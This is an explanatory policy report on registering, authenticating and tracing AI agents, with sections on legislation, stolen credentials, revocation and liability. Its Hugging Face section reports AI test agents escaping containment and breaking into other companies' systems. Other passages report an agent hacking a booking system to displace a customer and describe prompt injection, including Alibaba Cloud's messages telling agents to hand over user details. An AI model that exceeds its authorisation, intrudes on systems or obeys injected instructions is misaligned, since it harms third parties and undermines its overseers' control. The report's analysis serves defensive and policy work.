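A spending cap works on any agent, but a service that wants to admit only licensed agents needs somebody to keep a list of them. No US federal law in force creates one. China already makes some AI services register and plans a platform for agents, while the European Union and Singapore rely more on disclosure and advice. In early December 2026 the main measures stand as follows:

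| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Makes providers tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and provides for a database of high-risk systems |
| China's generative AI measures | Law since August 2023 | Make some services file their algorithms with the internet regulator |
| China's GB/Z 185-2026 | Published guidance | Covers identities for agents |
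| China's registration platform for agents | Planned in policy opinions of May 2026 | Would register agents |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Recommends an identity for each agent |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | US Senate bill, introduced July 2026 | Would make providers register and large platforms admit their agents |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) | US House bill, introduced July 2026 | Would penalise some bots that hide what they are |
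| Stop Rogue AI Act | US bill, introduced by September 2026 | Would set standards for agents inside organisations' networks |

Only the EU Act and China's generative AI measures bind anyone today, and both date from before agents were widespread.

### How the AI AGENT Act would work

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the most detailed plan for a register. He released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July. The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The introduced bill seems to keep the draft's main parts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it combines a right to use agents, guaranteed access to platforms, duties towards users and registration with the FTC.

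The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large platform on their behalf. The authorization must be limited in scope and revocable by the user. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface through which these agents could shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so a smaller ticket site could still refuse every agent.

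For a provider, the process would go like this:

1. It registers with the FTC before any of its agents uses a platform's interface. The FTC may accept self-attestation, in which the provider itself vouches that it meets the terms.
2. Within 180 days, the FTC or a certification body that the FTC recognises evaluates the registration.
3. If a recognised body certifies the provider's compliance, this creates a rebuttable presumption. In any dispute, the FTC starts from the view that the provider is complying, and somebody has to show otherwise.
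4. A platform can still refuse an agent if the provider hasn't registered, the customer has withdrawn consent, or the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity. It can also refuse one that fails the platform's own privacy and security standards.
5. The FTC can deregister a provider that violates its duties or whose agents do.

Most of these duties protect the user. An agent must safeguard the user's data, follow their directions and reasonable expectations, and take the care that a prudent person would. It must not profit at the user's expense or use their data for advertising. It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent then has the same duties. Users can't waive any of these duties by agreeing to the terms of service.

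### What a registration would prove

When an agent first uses a platform's interface, its provider's registration might prove only that someone filled in a form. The draft AI AGENT Act requires registration for access, but the evaluation can apparently come later. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide to the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the FTC as evaluating agents that have already registered. A provider could therefore operate on its own unverified claims for up to six months. If it updated its agent every week, it would have released about 25 new versions by the time the evaluation was due.

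According to the guide, registration would keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the personality quiz that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the maker of such an app could complete a self-attestation as easily as anyone else. The form would be more useful after an app had misused data, because the FTC could prove a false statement to the agency more easily than the misuse itself.

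Certification would be stronger evidence, because someone other than the provider would have examined the agent. The certification body would have to publish its standards and reassess agents periodically. The draft bars the FTC from recognising a body that any single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. Three large providers could still each supply a third of a body's revenue, which might make it reluctant to fail any of them.

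It is also unclear how a certifier would test an agent's loyalty. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that the technical means to govern agents in this way don't exist yet. Auditors would need a reliable record of what an agent did and why, and the agent's own explanation isn't reliable enough. Suppose an assistant buys a fan more expensive seats from a seller that pays the assistant's provider a commission. The assistant may have favoured the commission, or wrongly guessed that the fan cares more about the view than the price. Goodman expects such mistakes to be hard to distinguish from self-interest.

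A certifier could more easily inspect things like a provider's security, its contracts with sellers and its handling of complaints. That would resemble the FAA's certification of drone operators.

#### A broker on the register

The register would list providers, so, like a signed web request, it wouldn't distinguish between two customers of the same assistant. If the FTC deregistered a provider because of some of its agents, all its customers would lose access. The draft doesn't expressly bar the same people from registering again through a new company.

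The draft also counts anyone who runs an agent only for their own use as a provider, which could let a ticket broker register its own buying software. The software could then meet every duty of loyalty, since its user is the broker. The draft gives an agent no more access than its user has, so a limit of four seats per customer would still apply to each of the broker's accounts. But the platform would need other evidence to discover that one broker controlled thousands of accounts, and the registration might make the software look more respectable than it was.

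Even the agent's own records might not help. The draft requires a real-time record of an agent's actions, but the user can obtain it on request and tell the agent to delete it. This protects a fan's privacy but also lets the broker erase the best evidence of what its software did.

#### Checking the list during a visit

An impostor could copy a name from the register, so the platform would need a way to link a request to an entry, such as a public key that the register publishes for each provider. The platform would also need to check that the registration is still valid.

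The draft leaves this to later rules. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the FTC would have to set procedures for verifying requests. By the same deadline, NIST would have to identify open protocols or publish model standards for checking an agent's identity and registration status and for reporting revocations in real time. NIST could build on Web Bot Auth, though the IETF hasn't finished it.

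#### Who pays for a mistake

If a registered assistant bought twenty seats when the fan had asked for two, the site could use the register to find out which company to complain about, but not to determine who should pay. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill doesn't cover when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide the losses when a properly authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The firm's example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

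The FTC could seek penalties from the provider and would count each affected user as a separate violation, but penalties wouldn't necessarily compensate the seller. The draft addresses business losses from fraud, misuse or honest mistakes only by setting up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals.

Registration would also have done little about the incident that Warner cited when introducing the bill. That same day, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the incident shows why security duties, auditable records and the power to cut off malicious agents matter. But the proposed register covers agents that enter through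 a platform's official interface on a user's behalf. These agents were not acting for such a user and did not request access, and registering OpenAI would not have warned Hugging Face of the attack.

### A ban on hiding

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would not require registration. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with cosponsors Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the official record (U.S. House of Representatives, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, 2026). The text published by Lee's office, dated 17 July, defines a stealth bot as one that visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose. The disclosure must include a "valid and accurate" user-agent string and how the bot will use the content, such as for search indexing or AI training.

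Failing to disclose wouldn't be enough to break the law. The U.S. House of Representatives text has two prohibitions:

- Nobody may use a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

The second prohibition would probably have covered the agent that Cequence found at a telecom carrier, if its operator intended the disguise. It might also cover Perplexity's Comet. The first prohibition could cover Comet too, depending on how courts read "commercial operation". Amazon could argue that an assistant that ignores sponsored products burdens its business, but that argument is broad enough to threaten price-comparison tools as well. Amazon couldn't sue under the bill, because only the FTC and state officials could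 enforce it.

The definition of a bot has a similar problem. It covers any software that "accesses a website", and its examples include a "client" and a "user agent", terms that engineers also use for ordinary browsers. A literal reader might call Brave's user-agent string inaccurate, since it often copies Chrome's. A court would probably not treat a person's browser as a stealth bot, but the bill doesn't authorise the FTC to write regulations that could settle the question before a case reaches court.

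The bigger limitation is that the bill requires no signature. Using a false name, as in Cequence's marketplace attack, would often be a violation, but the marketplace still couldn't tell that the name was false. The operators were already trying stolen passwords, so another law might not have deterred them. The maximum penalty is $53,000 per violation, or about $22 billion if a court counted each of the 414,210 visits separately, but somebody would have to find the operators before collecting it.

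The bill would have more effect on established providers, because they can be located and have something to lose. If most of them identified themselves honestly, the remaining unlabelled traffic would be easier to study.

### Other lists in Congress

IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. The bill calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down potentially dangerous agents in government and corporate networks. An organisation can do this on its own network more easily than a ticket site can with visiting agents, because the organisation controls the accounts and machines involved. As with the first stage of NIST's project, a good list of the agents inside a company wouldn't by itself help an outsider who encounters one.

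Warner has also proposed a public registry of frontier models, the most advanced ones. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, includes the registry in the Secure AI Development Act, along with mandatory testing before release, led by the National Security Agency. Unlike self-attestation, this would involve an actual inspection, but only of the model. Thousands of companies might build agents on the same model, and its registry entry couldn't show which company had sent a particular shopping agent or what tools and permissions that agent had.

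### China, Europe and Singapore

China already registers some AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. The filing identifies the responsible company to officials and describes its technology. It doesn't identify individual running copies of an agent or show what a customer has authorised each copy to do.

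The platform planned in the May 2026 opinions could come closer, depending on whether it registers products or individual agents. An agent's identity would also need some technical form, which GB/Z 185-2026 addresses. China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its recommended ones GB/T, while GB/Z marks a guidance document that nobody has to follow. GB/Z 185-2026 could still gain legal force if a regulation cited it, as the draft rules on robot codes do with a voluntary standard.

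In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2026. If a fan's assistant phoned the box office, the clerk would have to be able to tell it was software. But when the assistant visits the ticket site, there may be no person to inform, and the Act doesn't require disclosure to the website. It also doesn't require the assistant to name its principal.

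The Act's database is for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It would not normally include an assistant that buys concert tickets. The provider enters the system's details and, for most of the listed uses, also carries out the required assessment itself. An entry is therefore closer to self-attestation than to a licence, though a provider that makes false claims can face penalties.

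In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published a framework advising organisations that use agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to whoever supervises it, and telling people when they are dealing with an agent. Following this advice would make it easier for an organisation to trace an agent's actions internally. But there is no official list for outsiders to check, so the ticket site would learn only what the organisation chose to disclose.

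### Who gets to refuse an agent

A register would have practical force only if it affected which agents platforms admit, and large platforms would rather decide that themselves, for which they have legitimate security reasons. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI notes that agents may ask for login details, financial and health records, and live control of a user's computer. An attacker who hijacked a popular agent could reach many customers' accounts at once, which was one of Amazon's stated fears about Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine lists as an open question how far guaranteed access for agents would give attackers more ways into a platform.

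Agents can also be expensive to serve. Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The draft would let platforms set reasonable limits on such traffic and charge for use beyond them, as long as the fees were proportional to the cost and risk.

The company that judges an agent's security may also compete with it. Amazon, for example, has its own assistant, Alexa, and an outside agent might send shoppers to cheaper sellers. Senator Mark Warner's office argues that guaranteed access would let start-ups compete with the largest technology companies on equal terms. The draft would require a platform with its own agent to give rivals a functionally equivalent interface.

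Goodman compares this to the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the US communications regulator made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. The regulator later set up a registration programme for such equipment, which makes the decision a fairly good precedent for a register. The precedent is weaker for agents because, unlike telephones, they may behave differently the day after they pass a test. The EU's more recent Digital Markets Act also requires large platforms to work with outside services, but Goodman points out that enforcing this against Meta and Apple has been difficult.

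The draft tries to limit refusals by making platforms explain them. A platform would have to file its security standards with the FTC, which would publish them. If the platform refused an agent for failing those standards, it would report the reasons to the FTC and notify the provider, which would have 14 days to fix the problem (a provisional figure, bracketed in the draft). The provider could also appeal, and the FTC could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the platform's own information.

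This procedure seems to favor the platform over a start-up. The platform can keep the agent out until the provider shows that it meets the standards, and the draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal. A large provider can wait several months, but a new one that depends on access to two or three big shops may run out of money first. A deadline for the FTC, or temporary access limited to low-risk tasks such as comparing prices, would make the appeal more useful to small companies without exposing customers' payment details.

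The FTC would also become a gatekeeper. Goodman warns that the registration requirement may rely too heavily on the agency's independence, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies. An administration could in principle deregister a provider it disliked, or be slow to act against one it favoured. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make this harder to hide, but the draft requires published reasons for the platforms' refusals, not for the FTC's deregistrations.

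Small developers would be at a disadvantage even if everyone acted fairly. Self-attestation should be cheap, but certification probably wouldn't be, and only companies that could afford it would get the presumption of compliance. Platforms might then treat certified agents as safe and examine the others more closely.

Stanford HAI mentions two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Under the draft's definition of a provider, a person who ran one to do their own shopping would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use a large platform's interface. If 100,000 people did so, the FTC and its certification bodies would have to evaluate more than 550 registrations a day to finish within 180 days, and they would probably do little more than read the forms. Exempting people who run an agent for themselves would remove this burden, but the ticket broker would use the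 exemption too unless it limited accounts or purchases.

Many of these people could avoid registration by running the agent in their own browser. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is written for agents that access platforms through a separate entry point, and doesn't address agents that act "as" the user through the user's browser. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet would also make it harder for a platform to challenge this kind of access as hacking.

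The effect of either bill therefore depends partly on whether the other passes. If only the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act passed, many agents would have to tell platforms what they are, as Perplexity refused to do with Amazon, but platforms would have no new duty to admit them. If only the AI AGENT Act passed, an honest provider would gain a right of entry by registering, but a provider that wanted to avoid the Act's duties could keep sending its agent through the customer's browser.

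## What happens when an agent is copied, its credential stolen or its instructions hijacked?

A register entry or credential has to refer to a particular thing. For an aircraft, that is the airframe, which is unique. An agent is harder to identify because its provider can copy it exactly, including its memory, and *AI Identity* notes that cryptography can't distinguish copies of a model or key from one another. The provider can also split an agent into versions that develop differently, or merge two agents into one.

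*How to Count AIs* opens with a story, set in 2030, about the confusion that copied agents could cause. A person lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models and with an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI comes to the person's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved one of the new routes.

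### What should an identifier name?

*AI Identity* separates identity into four levels, which correspond to the first four rows here. The key is a fifth candidate.

| What the identifier names | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Finding every agent with the same flaw | Thousands of unrelated agents may share it |
| Configured agent (a model with its instructions and tools) | Recognising a product | The provider, or an attacker, can change the configuration |
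| Instance | Investigating or stopping one running copy | It may exist for only a few seconds |
| Task that a principal delegated | Limiting what the agent may do | Several agents may share the task |
| Key | Checking a signature | Anyone who copies the key can sign too |

Chan and colleagues give each instance of an agent its own identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) does the same and compares the identifier to the process IDs that let an operating system restrict one program without stopping the rest. Hadfield and colleagues also want a record of each agent's genealogy, so that a copy can be traced to its original. No such record exists by default, and the person responsible for an agent may not know about other agents it has created. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company has to register a new subsidiary, while an agent can create other agents without registering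 them or recording the authority each one has.

*How to Count AIs* argues that none of the technical units is reliable, because the law needs to punish whatever has the goal. It compares two pairs of twins. In the first pair, each twin cares only about herself, so punishing one does nothing to deter the other. In the second, both are happy as long as either succeeds, so the law has to treat them as one. Copies of an agent could resemble either pair, and an outsider can't tell which. The paper's A-corp avoids the question by identifying a company instead of an agent. Whoever holds the company's certificate can spend its assets, so the agents that run it have a strong reason to share the certificate carefully, and badly run A-corps should eventually go bankrupt. That may work over several years, but in the meantime it won't protect a seller who accepts an order from someone using a stolen certificate.

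Asking an agent who it is doesn't settle its identity either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports experiments in which an agent could seem to resume a conversation normally while identifying itself as the underlying model instead of the persona its operator had set up. The study covered one model family in one setup, so it doesn't show how common this is.

For the concert order, the ticket site could record the key that signed it, the instance that used the key and the task it was for, so it doesn't have to pick a single answer. Each copy or new version would get its own key and a link to its parent. Merging agents is harder to handle. If an agent that holds the fan's payment card merges with one that reads email from strangers, the result has a combination of powers the fan may never have intended. Asking the fan for a new permission would be safer than adding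 the two old ones together.

### A copy without the key

Suppose someone obtains a copy of the fan's assistant, with its instructions and memory but not its key. The copy can still show the assistant's ID. Chan and colleagues call this attack, in which a genuine ID is attached to a different instance, "instance spoofing". It fails if the ticket site demands a fresh signature, because the copy can't sign without the key.

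A site that doesn't check signatures can't identify the copy by its behaviour, because the copy types and scrolls exactly as the original does. People may be easier to fool than websites. The copy could message one of the fan's friends, mention last month's concert and ask for money towards the next one. Nothing in the conversation would reveal the deception, so the friend would have to contact the fan some other way to check.

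### A stolen key

Someone who steals an agent's credential can impersonate the agent without copying it. The largest documented exposure of agent credentials was probably at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. It contained authentication tokens for all 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

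The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity. An outsider could have used these tokens to post and send messages as any agent on the site, including the best known. Some of the private messages contained credentials for other services, so the harm could have spread beyond Moltbook. Wiz describes what the tokens would have allowed but reports no actual misuse.

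Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The team secured the table of tokens in under two hours, but outsiders could still edit posts, and the team needed several more fixes to close the remaining holes by 01:00. Securing a database doesn't cancel a token that somebody has already copied, so the site also has to replace the tokens. Wiz's timeline doesn't include that step.

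Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* describes a smaller case, in which malware on a computer running OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, stole an access token, the device's private key, and the files that hold the assistant's persona and memory. Hudson Rock, the security firm that reported the theft, thinks the malware was searching for secrets in general and found these by chance. Someone with all of these files might be able to sign as the victim's device and also answer personal questions correctly.

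Credentials can also leak without a thief. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put decoy credentials into about two million prompts to AI services. Outsiders later used some of them, according to the newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Both cases are good reasons to keep passwords and keys out of any text that an agent reads.

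### A hijacked agent

A language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that material, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them as if they came from its principal. The agent's key and permission are genuine, so any action within its permission still passes every check.

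Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that influences a decision from information that grants authority. An agent can look up where to send a report in a company directory, but the directory entry doesn't authorize it to send more documents there. A person understands this without being told, but a model receives both the address and any supposed approval only as text.

A case from December 2026 shows why authentication doesn't prevent the hijacking of an agent's instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company's official tool returned error messages telling users' agents to send back details such as the user's login name, the agent's task and its operating instructions. The developer who noticed this checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The certificate correctly showed where the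 message came from, but that gave an agent no good reason to obey it.

Alibaba Cloud called the messages a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

Hijacking also calls for a different repair from theft. After a theft, the owner cancels the key and issues a new one. Cancelling a hijacked agent's key stops the agent, but if the injected text is still in its memory, a new key won't help until the owner cleans or restores that memory. Zhou and Zhang add that the agent may already have passed work to others, and that work can continue after the first agent's plan changes.

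Some systems try to prevent hijacking by labelling information by source and restricting what each source can influence. Text from a web page might then affect which seat the agent chooses but not which account receives the money. These rules depend on accurate labels, and strict ones interfere with legitimate tasks. For example, a fan may want the assistant to follow the ticket collection instructions on the venue's website. Narrow permissions and a confirmation at checkout don't prevent hijacking, but they limit the damage.

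### Making a stolen credential useless

The strongest protection against copying is a key that never leaves a hardware chip. But it ties the agent to one machine, so a provider that moves the agent to another server must issue and register a new key. Malware on the original machine may also be able to get signatures from the chip without extracting the key.

Another defence is to bind a token to its holder. *AI Identity* describes a design in which the agent signs the details of each request, along with the time and a nonce, using a private key linked to the token. Someone who steals only the token can't make the signature. The agent has to sign every request, and the site has to check each signature and remember recent nonces. This defence wouldn't have helped the OpenClaw user, whose private key was stolen along with the token.

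A vault stores the credential so that the agent holds only a reference to it. The vault either makes each request itself or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call. This would prevent many accidental leaks, since the agent has no password to expose. But the agent can't work when the vault is down, and the vault becomes a very attractive target. A hijacked agent can also still use the vault.

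These refinements don't matter yet for many organisations. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which 45.6% of respondents ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. When a shared key leaks, the owner can't cut off the thief without disconnecting every agent that uses the key.

### What a shorter lifetime buys

Suppose a site allows 10 requests a minute. Over a credential's full lifetime, a thief could make

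10 × 60 × 24 = 14,400 requests in 24 hours

10 × 5 = 50 requests in 5 minutes

These are maximums. A thief who steals the credential at a random point in its life will, on average, have half that time left.

The second figure applies only if the thief can't renew the credential. Many OAuth systems also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens. If the thief steals that too, the five-minute limit gives little protection.

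Whether the site enforces the rate also matters. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attack in which an agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or roughly 3,700 a minute across its accounts. At that speed, an agent could send more than 18,000 requests in five minutes, more than the slower thief could make in a day. Some harms take only one request, such as an order for twenty seats.

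Short lifetimes make much more work for the service that issues credentials. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 instances around the clock and their credentials expire at evenly spread times:

| | 24-hour credentials | 5-minute credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests a thief can make, at 10 a minute | 14,400 | 50 |
| Credentials each instance needs per day | 1 | 288 |
| Average load on the issuer | About 1 per second | About 333 per second |
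| Instances that lose access in a 30-minute outage of the issuer | About 2% | All |

Renewing credentials early helps instances keep running when the issuer is down. An instance that renews a 24-hour credential halfway through its life can run for 12 hours without the issuer. Renewing a five-minute credential at its halfway point allows only two and a half minutes and doubles the issuer's load to about 667 renewals per second.

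Short credential lifetimes also require accurate clocks, since a two-minute error is 40% of a five-minute lifetime. A delivery drone that lost its connection for ten minutes would be flying with an expired credential, and a police officer who checked it might reasonably take the drone for an impostor. I would use very short lifetimes for payments and longer ones for browsing and for machines that are often offline.

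### How fast revocation works

If a stolen credential is still valid, its owner has to revoke it. A 2025 breach at Salesloft, a sales software company, shows how long that can take. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to the company's development platform between March and June and stole tokens belonging to Drift, its AI chat agent. They used the tokens, mostly between 8 and 18 August, to take data from companies that had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

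Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025). The revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse and wasn't enough. On 28 August Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers also had tokens for other services, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The stolen data included passwords and access keys for further systems, which their owners had to replace separately.

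According to McDermott's dates, more than five weeks passed between the theft and the misuse. A 24-hour token would have expired long before August, unless the attackers could renew it.

For a relying party, the delay has three parts:

exposure = time to notice + time to revoke + time until the site learns of it

If the fan notices a theft after 20 minutes, the provider takes another 10 to revoke the credential, and the ticket site updates its revocation list once an hour, the thief has up to 90 minutes, enough for 900 requests at 10 a minute. The site could shorten the wait for the list to update by asking the issuer about every request, but this adds delay and load and reveals to the issuer where the fan shops. If the issuer doesn't answer, the site must either refuse the request, which blocks honest customers during an outage, or accept it and risk letting a thief through. A sensible compromise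 is to use the stored list while the agent browses and ask the issuer at checkout.

Delegation makes revocation harder because several principals may rely on the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that cancels a single link in the chain of delegations. If one fan withdraws permission from a shared payment agent, the agent can keep working for other fans who authorized it independently. This works only if someone keeps an accurate record of all the links.

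### Limiting identities per principal

Revoking one identity achieves little if its owner can immediately create another. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and the site didn't limit registrations. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was actually software. Fortune (2026) quotes a Wiz researcher who concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

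A limit on each account is easy to evade. The agent that attacked Perplexity used more than 40 disposable accounts, moving to a new one whenever it reached a limit. To stop this, a service has to count all of a principal's accounts together, so it needs to know which accounts share an owner. That usually requires an identity check, which honest customers have to go through too.

Capping the number of agents per person would also block some legitimate uses. The assistant in *How to Count AIs* started seventeen copies for one household job, and many legitimate tasks will probably work that way. A ticket site has more reason to limit how many seats a fan buys than how many agents they use, so it should apply its four-seat limit to all of a fan's agents combined.

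## Can an agent be traced to a responsible person without exposing everyone?

To apply one limit to all of a fan's agents, a ticket site has to know that they belong to the same person, but it doesn't need that person's name. If an agent causes harm, however, the victim needs to find someone to hold responsible. That takes five links:

| Link | What it connects | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The harm to a particular action | Nobody kept a log, or the victim never noticed |
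| Instance | The action to one running copy of an agent | Many copies share a key, or the copy used somebody else's credential |
| Provider | The copy to whoever runs it | The agent runs on an anonymous server |
| Principal | The copy to whoever sent it | The provider never checked who its customer was |
| Legal duty | The provider or principal to an obligation they broke | No law makes either of them liable for what the agent did |

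Tracing an agent to the person who sent it does not always establish who is responsible for what it did. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The new booking presumably showed who had sent the agent, but that person had asked only for a place in the class, and it is unclear who owes the other customer anything.

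### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face had good records of the attack on its systems in July 2026, but they didn't show whose agents had carried it out. The agents broke in on 11 July, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Hugging Face detected them in the week of 13 July, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company analysed the log with AI in hours instead of days, but still didn't know which model the agents used.

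The next day OpenAI got in touch, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to one of its tests of models' hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report explains that nothing connected this activity to Hugging Face at first. The connection emerged on 20 July from three matches:

- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had saved from an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.
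- Hugging Face had come across the same storage account in its own investigation.
- It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, ten days after the break-in and five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

A server's name in a log is weak evidence on its own, because an outsider may have misused the server. The three matches together are convincing because each company gathered its half of the evidence separately, and because OpenAI had good reason to hope the answer was no.

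The agents reached other companies' systems over the internet, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. This made the agents easier to trace, because OpenAI had its own evidence to examine. OpenAI could also switch the models off. If the agents had copied themselves to a rented server, that server's owner would have held most of the evidence.

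An agent ID would probably not have helped Hugging Face. An ID is useful when an agent presents it, and an intruder has no reason to present one. OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to reach the internet, so it would have had no reason to sign their requests to outside sites. A missing signature wouldn't have been a warning either, because signing is optional.

IDs might have been more useful inside OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to check whether OpenAI itself was a victim. If it had also searched its logs for its own agents' contacts with Hugging Face, it might have found the connection up to three days earlier. That search would have been easier if the log entries had identified the agent instance and its test.

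A provider's records can also reveal an intrusion that the victim missed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three hadn't noticed. Those two could learn of the intrusions only because Anthropic looked for them and disclosed them.

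### Who answers when an agent goes too far?

Identifying OpenAI didn't settle whether it was liable to Hugging Face. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken in, but that the law treats an agent very differently. An employer answers for an employee's act only if that act was wrongful. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that an agent can't commit a wrongful act unless it has a legal duty to violate.

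A criminal case would face a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues think a company might be reckless, and so liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, if it switched off a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. But the provision they rely on covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. The access itself must be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended it.

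They also cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread further and did more damage than he planned. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

Civil claims look more promising. The main dispute is whether a company should pay for any harm its agents cause (strict liability) or only when it was negligent. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, a victim would have to show that the company took too little care over testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo expects this to get easier, because after July 2026 no company can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable.

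The victim may not need to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, another law professor, compares such a case to one in which a driverless car runs a red light and a court can infer fault from the event itself.

Courts may never test any of this in the Hugging Face case, since the company's chief executive said it would not sue for now. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. In Europe, a new product liability directive will make it easier to claim for harm from defective software from December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face, and it probably wouldn't help a fan who had paid for too many seats.

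#### Twenty seats instead of two

A signed permission would be the best evidence of who made the mistake in the concert order. If it allowed two seats and the ticket site accepted an order for twenty, the site ignored a limit it could have checked. If the fan asked for two but the provider's software wrote twenty into the permission, the provider is the obvious one to pay. A fan who approved a permission with no limit has a weaker complaint. If hidden text on a web page misled the agent, the person who wrote the text is most to blame but will often be impossible to find, so the fan, the provider or the site has to bear the loss.

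Davis Wright Tremaine notes that existing rules on unauthorized payments offer only partial analogies. US debit card rules show how much can depend on the analogy. A customer who lends someone a card is liable for whatever that person spends, even beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop. If a card is stolen, a customer who reports it missing within two business days of noticing loses at most $50.

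If courts treated an agent like a friend who had borrowed the card, the fan would have to pay for all twenty seats. If a thief placed the same order with the agent's stolen key, the fan might owe $50 or nothing. The two orders could carry identical signatures, so who pays might depend on the provider's record of which instance signed.

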